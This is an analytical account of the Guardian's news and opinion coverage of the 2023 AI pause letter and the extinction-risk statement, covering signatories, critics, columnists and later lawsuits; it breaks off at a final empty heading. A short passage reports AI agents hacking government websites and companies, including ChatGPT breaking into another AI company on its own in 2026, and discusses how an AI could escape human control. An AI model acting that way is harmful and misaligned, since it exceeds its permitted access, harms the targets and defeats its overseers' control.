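# The Guardian's coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

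## The two statements and who signed them

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations issued public appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both made international news, and the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, covered them in its news and opinion pages.

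The pause letter and the extinction statement both deal at least partly with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Unlike the statement, the letter contains a long list of demands. Their signatories overlap only in part.

### The pause letter

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found, responded with the pause letter.

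The pause letter's central demand was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data.) The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly.

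The pause letter would have let some AI research continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and transparent. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing the work. Any system built under those rules would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would need new AI regulators, a way to track the most capable systems and the large data centres behind them, watermarks for synthetic content, and rules on who pays when AI causes harm. They would also need public money for safety research and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption from AI. A footnote gives four precedents for stopping a technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which alters organisms such as viruses to give them new abilities.

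The letter gives its reasons as four questions: should people let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation? The first two concern harms that were already under way or plainly close, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. A news report that presented it purely as a warning about the end of humanity would therefore have left out a good part of it.

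Some of the demands were vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a report for Fortune, noted that the letter did not exactly define a model's "power" or give a method for verifying a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which first appeared two days after the letter became news, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. It also stressed that the request was narrow, affecting only the handful of companies able to train such models and not products already on the market. In response to the worry that other countries would catch up, it said that six months was too short for that.

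According to the same document, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it. Many headlines led with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and at that time of Twitter, but Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) described the institute as funded primarily by Musk, citing the European Union's transparency register. However, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* carries a correction stating that the Musk Foundation was a major donor, not the primary one.

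The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but news reports of it began on 29 March, and DW gave that day as the publication date. The institute had circulated the text under embargo, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and false signatures got onto the list.

Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 by 31 March. The institute's page later showed 31,810. Its FAQ is dated 31 March but mentions more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, which is inconsistent with the Reuters figure for that day. The institute kept updating the FAQ, so these numbers are presumably from a later date. Articles that give "over 1,000" and "over 30,000" signatories may both be right, depending on when the reporters wrote them.

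### The extinction statement

The second document, which is 22 words long, states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not explain how AI might kill everyone, estimate how likely that is or propose what anyone should do about it.

The organisers deliberately kept the extinction-risk statement to one sentence. David Krueger, who then taught computer science at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to Fung (2023) in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk*, a report for CNN. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, told the Associated Press that one sentence could unite scientists who might disagree about which dangers were most likely and which remedies were best (O’Brien,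 2023, *Experts*). He told the New York Times that a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). A single sentence also tends to give people fewer small details to object to.

The Center's introduction also describes the statement as a way to create common knowledge, so that experts who took the most severe risks seriously would learn how many others did too. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private. Krueger, who told O'Brien of being mocked for such concerns in the past, thought scientists held back partly because they did not want to seem to be attributing consciousness or magic to machines. A short text suits these purposes, but its brevity also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signatory thinks should happen next.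 A newspaper that reported the names as support for any particular policy would have gone beyond what the signatories had agreed to.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim than the statement it announced. Its headline described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had endorsed the view that reducing the risk deserves priority alongside dangers such as nuclear war, which a person could believe while thinking AI extinction much less likely than nuclear war. Journalists who took their wording from the release repeated the stronger claim.

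Both organisations answered the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among its own concerns, and denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. Hendrycks wrote on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them.

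### Who signed which

The extinction statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of its release, by Roose's count. That was far fewer than the letter had gathered on its first day, but the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI and who had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed as well. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not, and the Center noted in its press release that Meta's leaders were missing. Signatories from outside computing included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, a former president of Estonia and the musician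 Grimes. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. Its best-known signatories were Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Bengio and Russell. O'Brien reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign it and rejected a voluntary pause.

The two documents shared many signatories, and both were signed by heads of AI companies. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a page on an electronics trade site, reproduces 28 of the letter's leading names. At least sixteen of them also appear on the Center's list as it stood in October 2024. Bengio and Russell signed both, as did Tegmark and Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, three research scientists at DeepMind,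 and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who had objected to being cited in the letter, signed the statement.

Musk, Wozniak and Harari are not on the statement's list, and neither is Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry who had signed the letter. The check covers only prominent signatories, so we cannot tell from it how many of the letter's 30,000 signatories would have signed the statement. But most of the letter signatories whom reporters were likely to mention also signed the statement on extinction. The large change between March and May was that the heads of the leading laboratories signed, which some critics attributed to self-interest.

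In April 2023, Altman told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video link that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also denied a claim in an earlier draft that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, and said the company would not start for some time. The published letter does not include that claim. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports a third complaint, that the letter left out other things OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety problems. Still, Altman told the same audience that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, according to Fox News.

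Six weeks later Altman signed a sentence with no technical nuance, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in Fortune in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Meyer added that the new text at least dropped the contentious call for a pause. That omission seems the better explanation for Altman's signing, because a chief executive could sign the statement, unlike the letter, without changing any plan for the next model.

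No pause took place. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had told a technology conference in France that the call was for the record and that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to it. Developers went on building larger models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Altman told reporters that the company had botched the launch and had to bring back the older model (Fortune, 2025). That year the Future of Life Institute went further than its earlier demand and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories.

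### News reports, columns and leaders

Some kinds of newspaper article reveal more about the paper's own views than others. A news report describes an event and what people said about it. Reporters are supposed to keep their own opinions out, so criticism appears in quotations. The paper's judgement shows in whom the reporter quotes, how early and at what length, and in the headline, which an editor usually writes.

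A signed column argues for its author's opinion, and printing it does not commit the paper to that view. Editors often run columns that contradict one another. A leader, which American papers call an editorial, is unsigned and states the newspaper's own position. If a Guardian columnist called the extinction statement a distraction, that would show that the paper was willing to publish the argument, but only a leader would show that the Guardian agreed with it.

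This account draws on headlines, bylines, scholarly studies and other outlets' descriptions of the coverage, because the full text of the Guardian's articles was not available. Where those sources do not establish what an article contained, the question remains open.

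## News reports and the critics they carried

The Guardian ran at least three news reports on the two documents. Alex Hern covered the pause letter on the day it became news, Kari Paul covered the dispute over it, and Geneva Abdul covered the extinction statement in May. Bibliographies list all three headlines, and other outlets summarised Paul's article. The critics' views are easier to establish, because most of the critics also spoke to Reuters or the BBC, or published their own replies.

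### Musk in the first headline

Hern's report of 29 March ran under the headline "Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI 'digital minds'". The headline puts Musk first, though "joins" avoids suggesting that the call was his. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, the six-month limit, the other signatories and the letter's worries about propaganda and jobs. "Digital minds" comes from the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", and the words are among the letter's most contentious.

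Leading with Musk was normal that day. TIME published Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023) one minute after midnight in New York, and the New York Times and Fortune also began their headlines with Musk. DW's headline instead began with "tech experts" and mentioned the pause's six-month length. The Guardian's choice therefore reveals little about the Guardian in particular.

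The letter's association with Musk may have affected the argument that followed, though. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that he had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. People who knew the document as Musk's letter could easily take it for an attempt to slow down a rival. Tegmark had to tell Reuters that the campaign was "not about one company".

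### False names and the follow-up

Paul's follow-up appeared on 31 March or 1 April, depending on whether one uses its web address or its bibliographic record. Its headline, "Letter signed by Elon Musk demanding AI research pause sparks controversy", again put Musk near the front and left out who was objecting and why. Reuters and Fox Business (*Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*) both stated in their headlines that the letter had used the objectors' own work as evidence. That is more damaging than a general controversy, and anyone who read only the Guardian's headline would have missed it.

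PC Gamer credits the Guardian with reporting that the letter faced harsh criticism from the very sources it cited. In *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily credits "The Guardian and others" with reporting that some of the roughly 1,800 signatures were false. The false signatures included those of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and LeCun, who had said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. According to the same article, the Guardian explained that the institute had probably not checked identities well enough before releasing the letter.

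These summaries do not show how much space Paul gave to each complaint, or whether she interviewed any of the critics herself. PC Gamer took its quotations from Reuters, and those in Asia Business Daily largely match the Reuters interviews. Second-hand accounts can also distort what critics said. Asia Business Daily reports that Dori-Hacohen called a halt to work beyond GPT-4 "meaningless", but neither version of the Reuters story includes that remark, and one reports that she agreed with some of the letter's points.

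LeCun's false signature did more harm than the one for China's president. Few readers would have believed that the president had signed, but LeCun was a plausible signatory, and he opposed the letter. PC Gamer credits Vice with the report on fake signatures and adds that the institute then introduced a process to verify each new name. Bengio's and Russell's signatures were still genuine, but an open letter gets much of its weight from its list of names, and for a few days nobody could take this list on trust. The Center for AI Safety avoided the problem with its May statement by confirming each signature individually.

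### The researchers whose work the letter cited

The letter cites twelve pieces of research to support its claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the environmental harms and biases of large language models. The title compares these models to parrots because, the paper argues, they string words together by probability without understanding their meaning.

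Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, objected the day after the letter became news. In a post that the technology news site ForkLog reproduced, she wrote that one of the paper's main points was the harm done by claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence. The letter had cited the paper to support that claim. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", and The Star ran the headline *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023).

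Mitchell had run ethical AI research at Google and was now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a complaint Altman echoed in April. She also said that the letter treated "questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

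The charge about supporters depends partly on who they were. At least one newspaper kept Reuters' wording about the Musk Foundation online without the correction. PC Gamer puts the foundation's 2021 donation at €3,531,696, which made it the institute's largest listed donor that year. This does not contradict the correction, because a foundation can be the largest donor in one year without being the main source of money over time. Asia Business Daily went further than Mitchell had, relaying an interpretation that the Musk Foundation would gain from a pause, but it did not explain how.

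Dori-Hacohen's objection differed from Mitchell's. In a 2022 paper, she and her co-authors had argued that present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also thought that serious risks short of extinction got too little attention. But she accepted that AI could contribute to a catastrophe and disagreed with the letter mainly about how, which makes it less surprising that she signed the extinction statement two months later.

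She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter since he bought it. She said Twitter's planned fees for access to research data were already hampering her laboratory's work on the subject.

Other researchers cited in the letter supported it, including Hendrycks, who told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which look unlikely but would be devastating. Together, the critics Reuters named had written only two of the twelve cited works. A headline such as PC Gamer's, about "the very researchers it cites", makes the criticism sound more widespread than it was.

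Tegmark defended the citations by arguing that citing an author implies only that the author endorses "that sentence", not the whole letter. This partly answers Dori-Hacohen, who agreed that AI poses serious risks. It does not answer Gebru, because she rejected the sentence itself. By Tegmark's own standard, the letter should not have cited her paper there.

### The *Stochastic Parrots* authors' statement

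On 31 March the four authors replied at length in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. Their main argument, given in the summary, is that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and result from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems.

The authors begin with the motives they see behind the letter, calling the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist" organisation in a passage that the blogger Per Axbom (2023) shared the same day. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, partly because so many people could live then. The authors associate it with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. They were not surprised that such an organisation had written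 the letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it and that press coverage had been so positive.

They write that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse. They name three harms that deserve attention instead: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build products that enrich a few; the spread of synthetic media reproduces oppression and pollutes the supply of information; and the concentration of power worsens inequality.

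The authors argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the software sound like the agent and draws attention away from the companies that made it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders," they write. They therefore want regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agree with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and point out that their own paper had proposed similar measures, but they think hype overshadows those parts of the letter.

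Finally, they reject the letter's suggestion that society will have to adapt to the disruption AI causes. They argue that the race to build larger systems is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and that people could decide otherwise.

The point about accountability is persuasive, but it does not settle whether extinction is a real risk. A company can be fully responsible for a system it has lost control of, just as the operator of a chemical plant is responsible for an explosion it did not intend. Whether AI systems could escape control depends on what they can do. The charge of distraction fits parts of the letter badly, because two of its four opening questions are about propaganda and jobs. Concerns among signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) included misinformation, job losses and concentrated power. The charge is fairer against the press, since the Guardian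 put the phrase "digital minds" in its headline.

Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported other critics' objections that many signatories were among those causing the problems, and that the letter favoured established companies, deliberately or not. The headline used "AI doom" even though the letter never mentions extinction.

### The extinction statement on the front page

Abdul's report of 30 May was headlined *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023), and the Center for AI Safety lists it in its online newsroom. The headline stays close to the statement: it keeps "global priority", which the signatories had endorsed, and contains no forecast about what AI will do. It omits the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war, which gave readers of the original a sense of scale. Vincent's report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, *Tech world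 warns risk of extinction from AI*, included both comparisons in its headline.

The Guardian's word "experts" is weak because it describes Hinton and Bengio well enough but also includes Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies were building the systems they were warning about. CNN's headline used "AI industry" and the New York Times's used "industry leaders", so their readers could tell that some of the signatories had a commercial interest. That interest soon became one of the main complaints against the statement.

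The story also made the Guardian's front page. In a column for the polling company YouGov, the broadcaster John Humphrys quoted three of that week's front-page headlines:

| Newspaper | Headline as Humphrys quotes it |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | "Risk of extinction should be global priority" |
| Daily Mail | "AI could wipe out humanity" |
| The Times | "AI pioneers face extinction" |

Humphrys may have been quoting loosely, but if he copied the Guardian's words exactly, the front page dropped both "by AI" and "say experts" and so stated the signatories' opinion without attributing it to anyone. His version of the Times headline literally means that the pioneers are about to die out, and "face" is perhaps a slip for "fear". The Daily Mail turned a call to reduce a risk into a claim about what AI could do. The Guardian's headline was the most restrained of the three, but it omitted "mitigating",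 so its literal meaning was that the risk of extinction should be a priority.

The Guardian's decision to put the story on its front page was a stronger editorial judgement than any choice of words, but according to Humphrys, the BBC was also leading its news programmes with it. This prominence served the organisers' aim. Hendrycks told Vincent that the Center had released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

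It is unclear whether Abdul quoted any sceptics. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* shows that a reporter could easily have found some. It reports in its fourth sentence, before naming the chief executives, that others thought the fears overblown. Further down, it quotes LeCun, who had tweeted that AI researchers mostly reacted to such prophecies with a "face palm", and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who was more worried about biased automated decisions that nobody can contest.

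### The case against the statement

Newspapers mattered more than usual to the sceptical side of the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position systematically, and that the distraction argument has circulated mainly in popular media. Most readers would have seen that argument only as a quotation of a sentence or two.

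A much fuller version appeared on the day of the statement, on the website of the AI research group fast.ai. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, fast.ai co-founder Jeremy Howard and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) accept that recent progress may have made it more likely that some future system will go rogue and wipe out humanity. They dispute the word "priority", arguing that a global priority should be both important and urgent, and that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent.

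They argue that if existing systems or their immediate successors really might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated. Since the signatories were doing neither, most of them presumably think that runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. In that case, the critics say, harms that people can already reduce should come first. The critics also doubt that a society that neglects today's AI risks would manage future ones any better.

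The dilemma is awkward for the executives, but they have two possible replies. The first is that a problem's urgency depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the harm arrives. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifteen years away and making it safe will take twenty has reason to start now, even without believing today's models are lethal. A chief executive might also believe that shutting down one company would just let its competitors take over. This second reply is convenient for a chief executive, and it strengthens the case for binding rules over voluntary statements.

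Lazar and his co-authors also object to the phrase "risk from AI", which suggests a machine acting on its own. They think a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage, and much sooner. On this point they were closer to the Center than the statement's wording suggests. According to the BBC, the disaster scenarios on the Center's website included people using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons and regimes using AI for surveillance and censorship. The astronomer Martin Rees, who signed the statement, told the Daily Mail that he worried less about a superintelligent takeover than about breakdowns in large interconnected systems such as power grids.

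Finally, they expect the greatest danger to come from people who use technology to accumulate wealth and control, and they regard the industry leaders on the list as best placed to do that. They think the regulations those leaders had proposed would further entrench the leaders' power. Gebru made a similar point in June at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, complaining that the warnings came from people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. In Scientific American that August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms that tools already on the market were causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

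Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, observed that some leading signatories ran the companies that could have carried out a pause themselves. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), paraphrases her remark from a press report. It is unclear whether that report appeared in the Guardian or the Observer, then its Sunday sister paper, so the remark cannot be counted as part of their coverage. Johnson also groups both documents as "the Pause letters", although the extinction statement contains no call for a pause. Whittaker's point best fits the heads of the leading laboratories, who had signed only the statement.

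Some people in the industry also used the distraction argument, including Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). A company that sells today's models has its own reasons to prefer that regulators not think about extinction, so commercial interest can favor either side of this dispute.

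### The organisers' replies

Both organisations said that nobody had to choose between addressing present and future risks, although the Future of Life Institute added that its published answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Hendrycks told the BBC that the two "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically" and that work on some of today's problems would help with later ones.

The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, gave the reply a firmer basis in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He applied a principle from ordinary risk management, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Sceptics about extinction would therefore have to show that its probability is extremely small before dropping the subject. Price adds that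 good governance has to deal with short-term and long-term risks together anyway. His principle justifies giving extinction some attention, but it does not establish that the subject deserves as much as nuclear war, which is closer to what the extinction statement's signatories called for.

Some people outside the two organisations also refused to choose between present harms and future risks. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a separate 2023 statement against AI harms, which Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who shared the statement, cited a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study that held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention.

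Researchers later ran an experiment to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. But Hendrycks's reply does not address the objection about power. Even if people can worry about both, the companies behind the warning could still shape the resulting rules, as Lazar and his co-authors feared. This objection is much weaker against the pause letter, because it asked the leading laboratories to stop their most valuable work and their chief executives did not sign it.

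## Columns, leaders and the paper's own position

The Guardian's opinion pages published both sides of the argument. On 2 April 2023, four days after the pause letter became news, they published a defence of it by Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter and whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its text. On 15 May, the novelist and essayist Stephen Marche dismissed talk of extinction as a distraction. Jonathan Freedland, a regular Guardian columnist, took the danger seriously in a column that John Humphrys quoted in the week of the extinction statement.

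### Russell and Freedland

*AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), a notice from Russell's own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises his article. Russell wrote that systems with abilities beyond human capacity were already loose in the world. That claim needs some qualification, since GPT-4 had absorbed far more text than any person could read but still made elementary mistakes. He also explained why hundreds of AI researchers had signed the letter and, following the letter closely, argued that governments must step in if the big technology firms refused to see the risks.

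Humphrys' piece for YouGov gives only a few lines of Freedland's column. Freedland called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "category leap" in the technology. AGI usually means software that can solve hard problems in many fields, whereas a narrow system might only play chess or read medical scans. According to Humphrys, Freedland meant a computer that no longer needs specific prompts from people and develops its own goals. This was once science fiction, but Freedland wrote that many experts now thought it was only a matter of time.

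That description combines broad ability with acting without instructions, but a system might be good at nearly everything and still wait for someone to tell it what to do. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation on British press coverage of AI as an existential risk, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers competence and autonomy but not where a system's goals come from, and the danger Freedland described depends mostly on the goals. If Freedland was right about the leap, the record of earlier technologies, which is where Marche's argument starts, is a poor guide to AI.

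### Marche's case against the apocalypse

Marche's column ran under the headline "The apocalypse isn't coming. We must resist cynicism and fear about AI". Horváthová analysed it closely, and from her account one can set out the argument in six steps:

1. Promoters of technology habitually exaggerate. They said that WeWork, an office-rental company, would transform commercial property and that cryptocurrency would transform banking.
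2. Predictions of doom are a form of advertising, because they help technology companies win credibility and investors' money.
3. Fear of AI resembles religious belief. It draws on popular culture and has little scientific basis.
4. The software does "statistical pattern-making", and people who fear it are treating it as if it were human.
5. Misinformation and economic inequality are real problems, but they are older than AI and have political and social causes.
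6. Society should therefore regulate concrete harms, such as the effects of social media algorithms on mental health and of automation on workers, and should not let talk of extinction distract it.

The WeWork and cryptocurrency examples show that enthusiasts can be badly wrong about a new business, but not that they usually are. Horváthová's own background chapter contains counterexamples. Americans at first saw the railways both as instruments of world peace and as fearsome evils, and around 2000 investors would fund almost anything that claimed a link to the internet. Expectations were far too high in both cases, yet both technologies changed the world. The amount of hype around a technology is therefore weak evidence of its importance, which has to be judged by what the technology does.

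By late 2026 Marche's comparison of AI to WeWork no longer fit. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, a report for the Associated Press, describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacking government websites and companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own. Nothing similar happened with WeWork. Marche wrote in May 2023, before these incidents, when scepticism about the industry's promises was easier to defend.

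However, an extinction risk does not follow from this. For AI to kill everyone, a system would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time, defeat people's attempts to stop it and obtain the means to kill on that scale. The 2026 break-ins make the first two easier to imagine but are little evidence of the third. They do not confirm Freedland's picture either, since an agent that hacks a company without being told to may still be carrying out a task somebody set it, in a way nobody wanted. Marche could still be right that the apocalypse isn't coming, even if wrong about the hype.

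His point about pattern-making is a useful warning against attributing minds to software, but how a program produces its output does not limit what that output can do. Code that breaks into a computer works equally well whether or not the program that wrote it understands anything. Horváthová also notes that Marche ends by calling AI an "alien" that even its engineers do not fully understand. She sees this as "enchanted determinism", a term from the researchers Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford for talk that presents AI as both magical and certain in its effects. The remark also raises a practical problem, because if engineers do not fully understand their systems, neither they nor a columnist can offer much assurance that the systems are safe.

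The comparison with religion is weaker still. Films probably shaped how many people imagined the danger, and Marche, according to Horváthová, used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* as good and bad models for thinking about AI. But some of the people who raised the alarm feared dangers that don't require robots. Dori-Hacohen worried about AI's influence on decisions about nuclear war, and Rees worried about failing power grids.

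Marche's recommendations are the most persuasive part of the column. They don't depend on the rest of it, so someone who feared extinction could support them all. Russell also wanted governments to act. Huw Price observed in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that most dismissals of long-term catastrophe come from commentators who think we should worry about serious short-term risks instead, which describes Marche well.

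### Who gains from the warnings

Marche made his claim about advertising two weeks before the extinction statement, so he cannot have been responding to the executives who signed it. But the claim fits their statement better than the pause letter, because publicly demanding a halt to a product's development is an odd way to attract investors. The extinction statement contained no specific demands on the companies, and an investor might take it mainly as evidence that their technology was powerful.

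The Guardian also covered a related complaint in its news pages. On 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Johana Bhuiyan reported on how the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic risk helps business. The report's bibliographic details show its subject but not its evidence or the people Bhuiyan quoted. Its subject differs from Marche's because a government's choice of emphasis can benefit companies even if everyone who signed the warnings was sincere.

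Ministers who spend their time on future systems have less of it for products already on sale, and rules about machines that do not yet exist cost today's businesses little. The British government also had commercial reasons to go easy on AI companies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded to the extinction statement by writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Humphrys points out that Sunak's chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had meanwhile talked about winning the global AI race. Ministers had little reason to resist the emphasis on apocalyptic risks, though none of this proves that they chose it to help companies.

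Many signatories had no company to promote. The extinction statement's first signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, and Hinton had given up his job at Google before he signed. Academics have interests of their own, such as research grants and public attention, but these hardly explain why a climate campaigner like McKibben or a constitutional lawyer like Tribe would sign. This is a good defence of the academics, but a weaker one of the executives, whose names attracted much of the press attention. A reader could reasonably believe Hinton but suspect Altman of self-interest. Even then, the suspicion would be a reason to look for independent evidence about the risk, because a warning can be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it.

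AI leaders' warnings have also been cited in a lawsuit against their companies. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. The complaint cites remarks by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Amodei had signed the extinction statement and Musk the pause letter, although the report does not mention either document.

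The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public's health or enjoyment, and cite past and possible future incidents. They reason that if the executives believe what they say, they should stop, which resembles the dilemma Lazar and his co-authors put to the signatories in 2023. But the plaintiffs want a court to make the executives stop.

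A company that has publicly described its product as a possible threat to humanity will struggle to argue that it knew of no danger. Even if the warnings were advertising, an opponent can read them out in court. But the lawsuit is poor evidence of what the executives intended in 2023. They may not have foreseen it, and a statement made for selfish reasons can still harm the company three years later.

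Companies' actions once the warnings became expensive to heed may be more telling. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI had by then halted training of its most advanced models, according to a spokesperson, and was waiting for further safeguards before it restarted. OpenAI's leaders had refused to sign the 2023 letter, which asked for a roughly similar pause of six months. The company's pause came during a lawsuit, so it could reflect real concern, legal caution or both. The spokesperson also asked for rules that covered the whole industry and "not just one company", which a firm would want whether it was worried about safety or about its competitors. Swenson reports that some other heads of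 AI companies had also come to support slowing down so that safety measures could catch up.

The November plaintiffs also fit poorly with the distraction argument. They are online safety and consumer groups, which usually campaign about harms people are already suffering. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names bioweapons and cyberattacks as the dangers and does not mention extinction. These groups used the executives' most extreme warnings to support a case that also concerned recent hacking. One lawsuit is weak evidence about public attention in general, but in this instance talk of catastrophe gave campaigners against present harms material for their case.

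### The search for a leader

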